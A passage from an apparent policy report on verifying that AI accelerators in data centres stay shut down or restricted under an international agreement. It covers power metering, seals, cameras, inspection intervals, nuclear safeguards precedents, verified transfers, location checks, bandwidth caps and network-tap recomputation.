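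**On-chip counters** are the easiest source of detailed readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and how busy the processor and memory are. Every NVIDIA processor since the Pascal generation has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the work. If the operator cooperated, they would show whether an accelerator was idle. But as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the readings have the same weakness as serial numbers read electronically, because the host's own software reports them and could replay an old recording. After a shutdown, the counters cannot confirm that an accelerator is off, because a de-energised accelerator returns no readings and neither does a running one with its management cable unplugged.

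**Satellite and thermal imagery** is the only evidence here that the other parties can collect without the host's permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images with 50-centimetre resolution can show cooling towers, substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators. They cannot show the accelerators, and they may miss other equipment because water-cooled chillers are generally indoors and hot countries may put substations inside buildings. The visible equipment is also better evidence of how much power a site could use than of how much it is using on a given day.

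Thermal images are more direct evidence of use, but the freely available ones are coarse. Landsat's thermal sensors have a resolution of about 100 metres, and the midday sun can deliver around 10 MW to a square of that size. That would mask a hidden load of 0.7 MW by day, and a host that knew the schedule could stop work whenever a satellite passed. Thermal images could support a claim that most of a 70 MW site has powered down, but not that all of it has. Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main verification methods, which seems right for a shutdown as well.

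### How much activity power data reveal

Researchers published several tests of these methods in 2026, most of them on a single accelerator. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A program trained on labelled recordings sorted them into AI training, inference and other work, with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. The 25 other tasks included recordings of the idle accelerator, so the 97 percent does not measure how often the method would misclassify idleness as work.

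*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test closer to what inspectors of an idle hall would need. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a detector only to the permitted conditions, which included idleness and inference. The detector raised an alarm whenever the current did not resemble any of them. On the test day, it gave one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idleness. The alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work of other kinds, and the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds.

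These results are impressive for one accelerator, but the false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. One false alarm every 8.35 hours on each of 100,000 accelerators would mean about 12,000 an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because this estimate is based on a single alarm. Kimpson's upper estimate is 0.6 an hour per accelerator. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm or by using one probe for a whole rack, but Kimpson did not test a probe on several accelerators. Idle recordings also varied from day to day. The detector flagged 9 percent of those made on one day and 0.1 percent of those made the day before.

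The host could also sabotage the detector. Inspectors must record the permitted conditions on the host's own machines, and if the host secretly trains during those recordings, the detector will treat training as permitted. Kimpson found that 90 seconds of training, mixed into about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. He therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the alarm by running known training. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish guilt.

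Inspectors do not need such recordings for a de-energised hall. They can test its meter by plugging in a one-kilowatt heater and checking that the reading rises by one kilowatt.

A separate question is how much work could hide in an accelerator whose total energy use looks idle. The formula that Kimpson and colleagues derived from their A100 measurements gives an upper limit. When the host declares no work at all, it reduces to:

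hidden share of capacity = ΔP / (r × F)

ΔP is the uncertainty in idle power, estimated at 41.2 watts after allowing for a 5 percent meter error. F is the accelerator's peak speed, 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, and r is the energy each hidden operation uses. The lowest value measured for r was 0.51 trillionths of a joule, which gives a limit of 41.2 / (0.51 × 312), or 26 percent of the accelerator's capacity.

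That figure overstates the danger, because the operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured part of a real language model processing real text in an 8-bit format, where each operation used at least 2.53 trillionths of a joule. The limit then falls to about 5 percent. Across 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent would equal the work of 5,000 running constantly, although Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend their formula to a whole facility. A de-energised accelerator has no idle power to be uncertain about, so any draw is a violation.

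### When only part of a hall is off

Many sites would have to keep some accelerators running for permitted users. Hidden work would be much harder to detect on these than on idle ones, because their power use depends on what they are computing. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, the energy used by one operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by nearly 2 with the numbers being multiplied. A host could make its declared work use unusually little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case, even inspectors who knew the format of the declared work could not use total energy to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the accelerator's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. Real schedules might never reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times a machine's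 capacity in a test.

The pattern of power use may be more informative than the total. In simulations of a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues looked for the one-second cycle of training in the readings of a single meter. When the host did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity bill or hourly log would not be enough. The simulated data are a serious limitation, especially because they had to invent their own model of how inference draws power. Inspectors of a shutdown should try to avoid having to tell training from inference on running accelerators, which is a problem for sites that change use.

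The host can electrically separate the permitted accelerators from those that must be powered down. It moves the permitted ones into their own rows or halls with their own feeders, then cuts the feeders to the rest. Each dead section then has its own meter, which should read close to zero however busy the live section is. Racks that mix the two groups have to be rearranged first. A GB200 NVL72 works as one machine, so it would make most sense to keep it entirely on or entirely off.

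Some other equipment must stay on:

- Cooling pumps and chillers serve the live section, and often the whole building. They belong on separate feeders, outside the boundary of the dead section.
- Storage servers hold customers' data and may have to keep running. They look much like other servers, so inspectors should open them to check that they contain no accelerators, and then record their normal draw.
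- Cameras, door locks, fire alarms and leak detectors have to work inside the dead section itself, but they need very little power.

For this last group, the agreement could limit the power supply instead of relying on a measurement. If the only live circuit in a powered-down section has a breaker that trips at 5 kW, that circuit can run at most seven H100s at full power.

The host's best remaining way to cheat may be to run a cable under the floor from the live section to a few racks in the powered-down section. The meter on the powered-down section's own feeder would still read zero, and if the live section had 50,000 accelerators working at full power, 1,000 more would raise its consumption by only 2 percent. Inspectors should therefore test for voltage at randomly chosen racks in the powered-down section and walk the aisles with a thermal camera, since servers drawing 0.7 MW would be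 obviously warm in a cold hall. The host could lay the cable an hour after the inspectors leave, so seals and cameras would have to cover the racks as well as the breakers.

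## Keeping accelerators off between inspections

If inspectors test every rack for voltage and find none, they know only that the racks are off at that moment. After they leave, the host could close the breakers, train a model for three weeks and open the breakers again before the next visit, when the inspectors would get the same readings. The host could also spread one training run over several gaps between inspections, because training programs save their progress as they go. Inspectors therefore have to leave behind either something that keeps a record or a person to keep watch. How good this monitoring must be depends on how much the host could do before anyone found out.

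### How often to check

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. A site with 100,000 H100s would then perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would take about 7 hours to pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

A looser agreement might set the limit at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times the figure Scher and colleagues list for OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-120B. The same site would need 146 days to reach that limit, or 58 days if the host used 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed.

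| H100s restarted | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |

The worst case for the inspectors is a host that starts cheating just after they leave. They come back one interval later, discover the violation and report it, and the other parties then need time to respond. All of this has to fit into the time the host needs to restart the site and finish the training:

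longest safe interval = restart time + training time − reporting time − response time

Suppose the host needs six hours to restart, the inspectors need a day to report, and the other governments need 30 days to agree on sanctions and for those sanctions to have an effect. Under the looser limit, the longest safe interval between inspections is about 115 days. Inspectors would probably want two chances to catch a violation, so they might visit every eight weeks.

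Under the 10²⁴ limit, the longest allowable gap between inspections is about minus 30 days, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough. Even if the other parties could report and respond instantly, inspectors would have to return every 13 hours. Unannounced visits at random times, averaging one a day, would have a 42 percent chance of falling within any given 13-hour period. A strict limit therefore requires live monitoring, and probably some way to slow a restart.

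The 115-day figure also depends on inspectors being able to tell at each visit what has happened since the last one. If they only measured voltage, the host could switch everything off for each visit and train models in between. A month at full speed yields about 10²⁶ operations, so the host would exceed even the looser limit in five months. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 146 days to train now would take 49 days next year. Parties that care about what a model can do would have to shorten the interval between inspections accordingly.

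### How a seal works

A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened a door. It does not lock the door, and anyone with pliers can open most seals.

To seal a rack, the inspector threads a wire through holes in the door and the frame and joins the ends inside a small metal capsule that cannot be reopened without damage. The inside of the capsule has random scratches, which the inspectorate photographs before issuing it. Without this record, the host could cut the seal off and fit a copy with the same number. On the next visit, the inspector checks the wire for cuts and splices, replaces the seal and sends the old capsule to a laboratory, where staff open it and compare the scratches with the photograph.

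Other designs replace the wire with optical fibre. In one, the capsule cuts some strands of a fibre bundle at random, and the pattern of bright and dark points at the end serves as a fingerprint that an inspector can photograph on the spot. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a fibre loop and log the time if the light stops, whereas a cut wire shows only that somebody opened the door at some point since the last visit. An electronic seal that can also transmit would raise an alarm within seconds.

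In a powered-down data centre, seals could go in five places.

| Place | What the seal holds shut | How a host might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers | The handle, locked open, and its cabinet | Run a cable from another supply |
| Busbars, the metal bars that distribute current | A cover over a gap where a section has been taken out | Bridge the gap with a cable elsewhere |
| Rack doors | Front and rear doors | Unscrew a side panel or lift the door off its hinges |
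| Network trunks, the main fibre bundles between halls | Caps on the disconnected ends | Lay new fibres |
| Stores of removed parts | The door of the room, or each crate | Use spares that nobody declared |

Breaker seals are the cheapest, since there are far fewer breakers than racks, but they are also the easiest to bypass. Rack seals protect better because they enclose the accelerators themselves. Inspectors would first have to secure the racks' panels and hinges so that nobody could remove them from outside.

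The site has 3,125 racks with two doors each, so it needs 6,250 rack seals. Checking every seal, at two minutes per seal, takes about 208 hours of work. Checking a sample is much quicker. The host must open at least 32 racks to run 1,000 accelerators where they stand, and under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who check 278 racks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the opened racks.

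Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger device, a secure processor attached to each accelerator in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could be ready within two years and then retrofitted to existing chips. The device would prevent some violations as well as record them, but a host would be reluctant to accept one that might destroy a $30,000 accelerator by mistake.

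### Cameras, residents and remote sensors

Cameras can show what happened between visits, including who opened a rack and what they carried away. If the racks stand in rows of 20, the site has about 156 rows, so it might need 160 cameras to cover the aisles. Each camera should sign its images with a secret key so that the host can't replace them with an old recording, and it should raise an alarm if the view goes dark or the lens is blocked. If a camera only stores its images, nobody sees them until the next visit, so it reveals a violation no sooner than a seal would. Under the 10²⁴ limit, the cameras would have to send images out of the building as they take them.

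Resident inspectors can investigate an alarm and demand a voltage test at any rack within minutes. Keeping two on duty at all hours takes about ten people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and illness. The inspectors can't watch 156 rows at once, and the host can expel them, although expulsion would be a warning.

A remote sensor, such as a power meter on a dead feeder, could send a signed reading every minute. The host can cut the sensor's connection, so inspectors must treat a missing reading as an alarm and have the right to enter quickly. If the readings stop at midnight and a resident inspector reaches the hall by 1 a.m., the host has used only one of its 13 hours. Accidental faults would also cause alarms, and inspectors would need trials to find out how many.

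The monitoring equipment must not all depend on the same cable or network switch. If a camera and a meter are each down 1 percent of the time, independently, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a switch, one fault can cut off both for as long as the repair takes.

Monitoring would be easier in a data centre designed for it. Schaper warns in *Monitoring and verifying the storage and disposition of fissile materials* that installing monitoring equipment in an existing nuclear plant is much harder than planning for it during design and construction. For closed military plants that still contain secrets, she recommends relying for a limited time on seals, cameras and observation from outside. The same approach might suit a data centre whose owner does not want foreigners examining its network, provided that inspectors completed their inventory before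 the building was sealed.

### Slowing the restart

Removing parts that the accelerators need can make them slower to restart. If each of the 12,500 servers has six power supplies, removing them all leaves 75,000 to refit. At two minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or about six days for 50 technicians working eight-hour shifts.

But a state that has decided to break the agreement will use more than 50 technicians. With 500 on each of three daily shifts, it could refit the power supplies in five hours. The same workforce could put all 100,000 accelerators back into their servers in about a day, a job that would take 50 technicians a month. Removing the parts will delay a determined host very little if they are kept in a sealed room in the same building.

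Storing the parts where the host cannot simply fetch them would gain much more time, for instance in a third country under joint guard. The host would then have to replace them, so the delay depends on which parts the inspectors took:

- **Power supplies** stop every server from starting, but many companies make them and a host could secretly stockpile spares.
- **Busbars** are bulky and slow to fit. However, they are basically shaped metal, and a competent workshop could copy them.
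- **Network switches** for large clusters are more specialised and come from fewer suppliers. Without them, the servers can still start, but each works alone, and eight H100s at 40 percent of their peak would need ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Removing the network switches is less reliable than that last figure suggests, because a host might connect the servers through slower, ordinary equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres act as one, and the same methods would help a cluster with a poor network. Removing both the power supplies and the switches seems best, since the host would have to replace two different sets of parts.

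If replacing them took 45 days, the longest safe interval under the 10²⁴ limit would rise from minus 30 days to about 14 days. Inspectors could then visit every two weeks instead of relying entirely on live alarms.

The cost is modest compared with that of the shutdown. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, and at that price the site's accelerators cost $3.1 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each year of shutdown wastes about $625 million. Six days of refitting would add about $10 million. An honest host would not face the 45-day delay, because the parties could return the parts before an agreed restart.

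Handling can also damage the hardware. Static electricity can destroy components, connectors wear, and dust on the end of an optical fibre can block the signal. If 1 percent of the accelerators failed as a result, replacing them would cost about $31 million. This is a good reason to remove power supplies and switches, which leaves the accelerators untouched, rather than pull the accelerators out of their servers. Long storage can also cause damage, for example through condensation in an unheated hall or corrosion in standing coolant. Tests would be needed to measure the actual failure rates.

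### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under the 1994 Agreed Framework, and the United States promised to arrange new power reactors for it in return. The freeze covered a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a plant that made its fuel, a reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction.

IAEA inspectors stayed at the site continuously for eight years. An IAEA account of their work describes 15 cameras that ran 24 hours a day. The inspectors worked in pairs, typically for two weeks at a time. They usually announced their visits the evening before, but they could also make surprise inspections within an hour.

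On 12 December 2002, North Korea told the IAEA by letter that it was ending the freeze. It asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras and threatened to act alone if it did not. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the surveillance equipment on 21 December. The inspectors informed the agency's director general the same day. On 22 December, the North Koreans did the same at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December they had done so at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. They said that the reactor would restart within one to two months. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

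North Korea gave nine days' warning by letter, and the inspectors reported the first cut seals the day they were cut, which is about as well as monitoring can do. The response failed because the director general repeatedly urged North Korea to leave the equipment in place but could not compel it to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own proposal. Its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, so they rely on sanctions and stronger measures for those.

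The other parties had weeks before the reactor could run. PBS (2002) reported that it needed some 8,000 fuel rods to start. A data centre could restart accelerators that are still in their racks without a comparable delay.

The seals also could not detect activity elsewhere in the country. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, which the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover. The IAEA also never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before the freeze. In 2000, according to an IAEA history of the dispute, the agency estimated that verifying North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years.

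### The shut plutonium reactors

The United States and Russia monitored each other's closed reactors under an agreement of September 1997. By then, the United States had shut all 14 of the reactors that had made plutonium for its weapons, and Russia had shut 10 of its 13. A White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) says that monitors from both countries would install seals or other equipment at the closed reactors and check it periodically, to ensure that nobody could restart a reactor undetected. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, confirms that American and Russian personnel regularly inspected the closed reactors and mentions no restarts.

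Periodic checks were reasonable because several of these reactors had been closed for years and restarting one would have been a major undertaking. The arrangement was also reciprocal, so each side had to accept whatever checks it demanded of the other. Both features would help an agreement on AI, but making accelerators similarly hard to restart would require removing parts.

The agreement's main difficulty was the three Russian reactors still running. They produced enough plutonium each year for about 300 weapons, but they also supplied heat and electricity to nearly 300,000 people in Siberia. A 1994 agreement to close them by 2000 never took effect because the two governments could not agree on who would pay for replacement power. The 1997 agreement proposed modifying the reactors instead, but technical and political obstacles prevented this. In 2003 the United States agreed to fund replacement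 power plants. The first reactor closed in April 2008, according to NNSA's *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008), and the other two have since closed.

The reactors ran openly throughout, so this failure was obvious without seals. Accelerators that serve hospitals or banks could cause the same problem. Their owners will ask for an exemption until somebody provides a substitute, and the exemption may last for years.

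### Iran's stored centrifuges

The centrifuges Iran uses to enrich uranium resemble accelerators more closely than a reactor does, because a state can count them, store them and later reinstall them. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran took thousands of centrifuges out of use and stored them at its Natanz plant under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could take some out of storage to replace machines that broke.

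The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring the deal required. Many of the cameras continued to record, but Iran withheld the recordings from the IAEA. In June 2022, Iran had the cameras removed. The IAEA knew about both steps immediately because Iran announced them, but it could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. It eventually concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and stock.

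The loss was serious because workshops could build new centrifuges, which a seal on the store of old ones can't detect. An inspectorate that stores 75,000 power supplies would have the same problem unless it also watched the factories that make them. As with the unseen recordings, inspectors may never get the footage if the host holds the only copy, so cameras in a data centre should send their images abroad or at least leave a second copy with the residents.

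### After a camera fails or a seal breaks

A broken seal does not prove cheating, since a technician may have caught it with a ladder. Inspectors can say only that they confirmed the accelerators were off until a certain date and cannot confirm it afterwards. In 2002, even after North Korea had openly cut IAEA seals, the agency reported that it was "unable to verify" that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, rather than reporting a diversion.

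Inspectors can calculate the most computation the host could have done during the gap. Suppose they find one broken rack seal 30 days after the last check. The 32 H100s in that rack could have performed about 3 × 10²² operations, which is 3 percent of the 10²⁴ limit, so the broken seal calls for an explanation and a replacement. If inspectors had lost sight of the whole site for those 30 days, the figure would be 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, and the gap would be an emergency.

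Other instruments, such as an electricity meter, may cover a gap in the camera record. A powered-down hall that uses 50 kilowatts for its lights and cameras consumes 36 megawatt-hours in 30 days. Running 100,000 H100s for the 7 hours needed to reach 10²⁴ operations would take at least another 490 megawatt-hours. If an independent meter recorded a total of about 36 megawatt-hours, a failed camera hardly matters, unless the host brought in power that bypassed the meter. Inspectors should choose meters that keep a running total even when they lose communication.

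If nothing closes the gap, inspectors have to rebuild the baseline. After the seals were cut, the IAEA asked North Korea for the return of the seals and cameras and for new measurements of the nuclear material. In a data centre, inspectors should replace the seals first, so that nothing moves during the count. They then repeat the full count, which would again take ten teams about 26 days, and match each board by its tag or fingerprint. If the tags and fingerprints are missing or damaged, inspectors need to restore power to a sample of boards and repeat the workload tests.

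Old records may not be enough to establish what happened between inspections. Schaper reports that when the United States published the history of its plutonium production, the measured stock differed from the estimate by 2.8 tonnes, enough for about 1,000 warheads. Poor records and inaccurate measurements could explain the whole difference. Data centre inspectors should also expect discrepancies, and the agreement should specify in advance how large a discrepancy triggers a full recount.

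Schaper notes that radiological measurements in a closed nuclear plant can help to reveal what it produced in the past. Accelerators leave no such residue. Some components count the hours they have been running, but the host's own software reports the number. A recount can show that all 100,000 accelerators are present and switched off, but the host may have trained a model during the gap and already copied the file to another building. The new baseline therefore covers only the period after the recount.

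## Moved to another site or another use

An agreement might let the host move some accelerators to a supervised site or keep running them on permitted work, such as answering customers with an existing model, instead of switching them off. Inspectors would then need to verify where an accelerator is, what it is used for, or both. They can confirm its location when it arrives, then rely on the site's seals and cameras to detect any later move. But an accelerator can switch from serving a chatbot to training a model at any time without anyone touching it, so inspectors must keep checking its work for as long as it runs.

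### A verified transfer

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would move many smaller clusters to larger sites. Article V requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and the Technical Body must approve the move before the chips leave. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chips cross a border, both states must agree with the Technical Body on the route, custody and receipt. A state that moves chips in an emergency can report it afterwards, and the Technical Body then verifies what happened. The draft doesn't describe what inspectors would do with the crates.

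Suppose a company closes a small data centre and sends its 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers, to a larger one. At four servers to a pallet, they fill 32 pallets, or roughly one lorry. They cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the chips could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days, so it would be serious if the lorry went missing for a few weeks.

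The notice should list the serial number and tag of every accelerator, the crate it will travel in and the rack it will go to. Fourteen days' notice gives inspectors enough time to reach the site, but it also gives the host time to prepare dummies with matching labels. Inspectors therefore need to authenticate the accelerators before shipment, while they still have power. By the IAEA's formula, if 16 of the 1,000 are dummies, testing 170 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

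After the shutdown, inspectors seal each crate and can either escort it or track it with a device inside. A tracker reports only its own position, so it is useful only if the seal shows that nobody has separated it from the servers. A host could also jam or imitate the satellite signals the tracker relies on. An escort is harder to fool and, for a single lorry, not very expensive. If a six-hour drive takes eleven hours and nobody can account for the delay, inspectors should treat the whole load as unauthenticated.

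On arrival, inspectors check the seals before anyone opens a crate, then match every board to its tag or fingerprint. At ten minutes a server, one team needs about 21 hours. It is worth sealing each crate as well as the lorry, because one broken crate seal then puts only the 32 accelerators in that crate in doubt. Finally, the inspectors test a fresh sample under power, in case somebody damaged or swapped parts without disturbing the tags.

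The draft requires states to update their registers only every 90 days, so an accelerator could drop off one site's list months before it appears on another's. A third list, of accelerators in transit, would prevent this, because every accelerator would then be on exactly one list each day. Inspectors should also return to the empty hall and cut its feeders. Otherwise the host could refill it with undeclared accelerators, and the building would look as busy as before.

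Repairs would strain these rules more than planned moves would. Assuming that 5 percent of a site's 100,000 accelerators fail each year, about 14 a day would need to go to a workshop, and the host can't give two weeks' notice of a failure. It would probably work better to put failed accelerators in a sealed store on the site, which inspectors would empty in batches under a standing approval.

### Checking location from a distance

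Inspectors might avoid some of this travel by checking an accelerator's location remotely. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known places around the world send the chip a request and time its reply. The chip signs the reply, as it does in attestation.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away, or 750 if the signal went by radio, which is faster. The host can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not nearer.

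Real cables take detours, and switches and the chip itself add delay. Every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 kilometres. The delays to two buildings 10 kilometres apart differ by only a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network traffic could easily hide. The method can therefore show that a chip has not gone to another continent, and perhaps that it is still in the same country if the country is large, but not that it is in the declared hall.

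Timing does help against a dummy server that forwards the question to the real accelerator. If the accelerator is 1,000 kilometres away, the detour adds at least 10 milliseconds. But if the host had extracted the accelerator's private key, the dummy could reply promptly by itself. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought mechanisms able to resist a state cheating in secret would take another two to five years to develop. Timing also can't locate a powered-down accelerator, because it can't reply.

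American interest in the method comes from export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification on advanced chips before export, starting six months after the bill became law. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that can report where a customer's accelerators are. Installation is optional, so the software does not constrain a state, though it may help an honest owner find stolen hardware. A rival state may also distrust any such feature from an American company. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

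### Conversion by limiting bandwidth

Once an accelerator is in the right place, inspectors have to determine what it is being used for. One approach is to change the network so that training becomes impractically slow but inference can continue.

To train a large model, developers usually split the data among groups of accelerators. Each group computes a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for every parameter (internal number) of the model. The groups average their gradients, correct the model and start the next step. For a model with 10¹² parameters, a gradient at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes and takes about 4.4 hours to cross a link of 1 gigabit a second. Inference on text sends only words in and out, which takes kilobytes a second.

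Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of 128 accelerators. Each pod keeps its fast internal links, but only 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second may pass between it and anything outside it. They based the figures on Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. Training it would require each pod to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second, while inference would bring in about 85 kilobytes of text a second, some 1.5 million times less. The inference figure is extrapolated from a group of 16 accelerators, so it could be far from accurate.

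*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) reaches a similar answer by a different calculation, using figures for Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a month and had computing capacity of roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. That comes to about 20 kilobytes a second for every 100 H100-equivalents.

| Speed of the link | Time to send a 2-terabyte gradient | Time if compressed 100-fold |
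|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second (typical inside a data centre) | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second (a home internet connection) | 1.9 days | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second (the proposed cap) | 185 days | 1.9 days |

A cap is attractive because inspectors can verify it without seeing the host's code, models or customers' text. They would check the cables and switches that enforce the limit, seal them and monitor them with cameras. They would also have to control the supply of approved cables and switches, in case the host tampered with them beforehand. Each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry useful training traffic.

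However, the cap would hinder ordinary work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that briefly opens the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. They are unsure how to handle images and video, which need far more bandwidth than text, and suggest confining such work to certain pods under closer supervision.

### Training that needs less communication

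A host determined to train under the cap would exchange gradients less often. In a Google method called DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the pods then average the accumulated changes. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a 150-million-parameter model learned about as well as normal with 500 steps between exchanges. A model seven times larger did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps between exchanges.

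The host can also compress what it sends. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the developers of a 72-billion-parameter model compressed its gradients 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Rahman also simulated a developer with many small sites, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection. Training this way cost about three times as much as in one data centre. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could pass 10²⁴ operations within two years, and 34 sites could pass 10²⁵ for about $31 million. The simulation suggests that a cap of 100 megabits a second would achieve little, although it extrapolates from smaller experiments and efficiency drops steeply with hundreds of sites.

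Scher and Thiergart allowed for some of this by assuming that a host could cut communication 100-fold by compressing data and another 100-fold by exchanging it less often. They set their cap so that training Llama would still be about 100 times too slow. They also considered a host that gives each pod a few of the model's layers and has it pass intermediate results to the next pod. Even with 100-fold compression, such a host would process about 1,250 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

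The weak point is the assumption about how often pods must exchange results. Clymer cites a paper in which separate "expert" models were each trained for about 10,000 H100-hours before being merged, which would take 100 H100s four days. A Llama-sized gradient, compressed 100-fold, crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in 18 hours. If the pods kept computing during the transfer, the cap would hardly slow a host that merged every four days. Pods that train separately do lose some of the benefit of training together, and it is unclear how well the savings from compression and infrequent merging combine in a very large model. Still, relying on a cap alone means assuming that nobody will get them to combine well.

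The loading window is an even bigger loophole. At 400 gigabits a second, a pod could send a complete uncompressed Llama gradient in 16 seconds, and a window every 48 hours would be twice as often as this host needs. Inspectors could restrict the fast link to carrying data into the pod, and allow only a file whose hash matches that of an approved model.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it is mostly inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step then adjusts the model. Clymer imagines a host that generates attempts on its declared inference servers, which make up 95 percent of its computing capacity, and does the training at a secret site with the other 5 percent. The host must send each new version of the model to the inference servers, which takes about eight hours for a 3-gigabyte expert model at 100 kilobytes a second.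 Developers normally update the model every few minutes, but Clymer thinks they could tolerate this delay. The host must also get the most informative few percent of the attempts out past the inspectors.

A bandwidth cap can't stop this, because the traffic looks like text and is no larger than that of ordinary inference. Inspectors would have to check whether the approved model generated the text.

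### Network taps and recomputation

The most detailed plan for doing so is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, calls it a working draft and invites experts to find its flaws. The plan uses existing accelerators and tries to avoid any digital chip that both sides would have to trust.

It works roughly as follows:

1. A tap copies all the traffic on the cable between a pod and the outside world and computes hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the building, and the host keeps the original traffic.
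2. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host must produce the traffic behind them and put it into a sealed auditing room on its own site.
3. Three separate computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the declared model on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs.
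4. If the three computers agree, the room releases a brief verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The host worries that the inspector will use the equipment to steal its secrets, so it receives a copy of everything the equipment sends. A passive splitter makes the copy. The splitter is just two glass fibres fused together, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The host also relays the signal through its own electronics to remove any message hidden in the light or the timing. The inspector gets a copy of the relayed signal and can see that the host changed nothing.

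Reproducing a model's output exactly is difficult because accelerators round differently depending on how they divide the work. Cankaya argues that the results can match to the last bit if the host records its hardware type, software versions, model file, division of work between chips and the number of requests it processed together. Most of these rarely change, so the records would be small. If reruns matched perfectly, even one word that differed from the original output would need an explanation.

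As in the inventory, inspectors need relatively few checks. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data centre is.

But the plan depends heavily on physical security. A host could bypass the tap with a radio or by sending signals along the power cables. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be kept below a few kilobits a second but not eliminated, and expects that cameras or guards will have to watch the equipment throughout. Some parts do not exist yet, including a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic at full speed and is hardwired to prevent tampering. Accidental faults will also cause mismatches, so both sides would need an agreed way to investigate them before either accuses the other of cheating.

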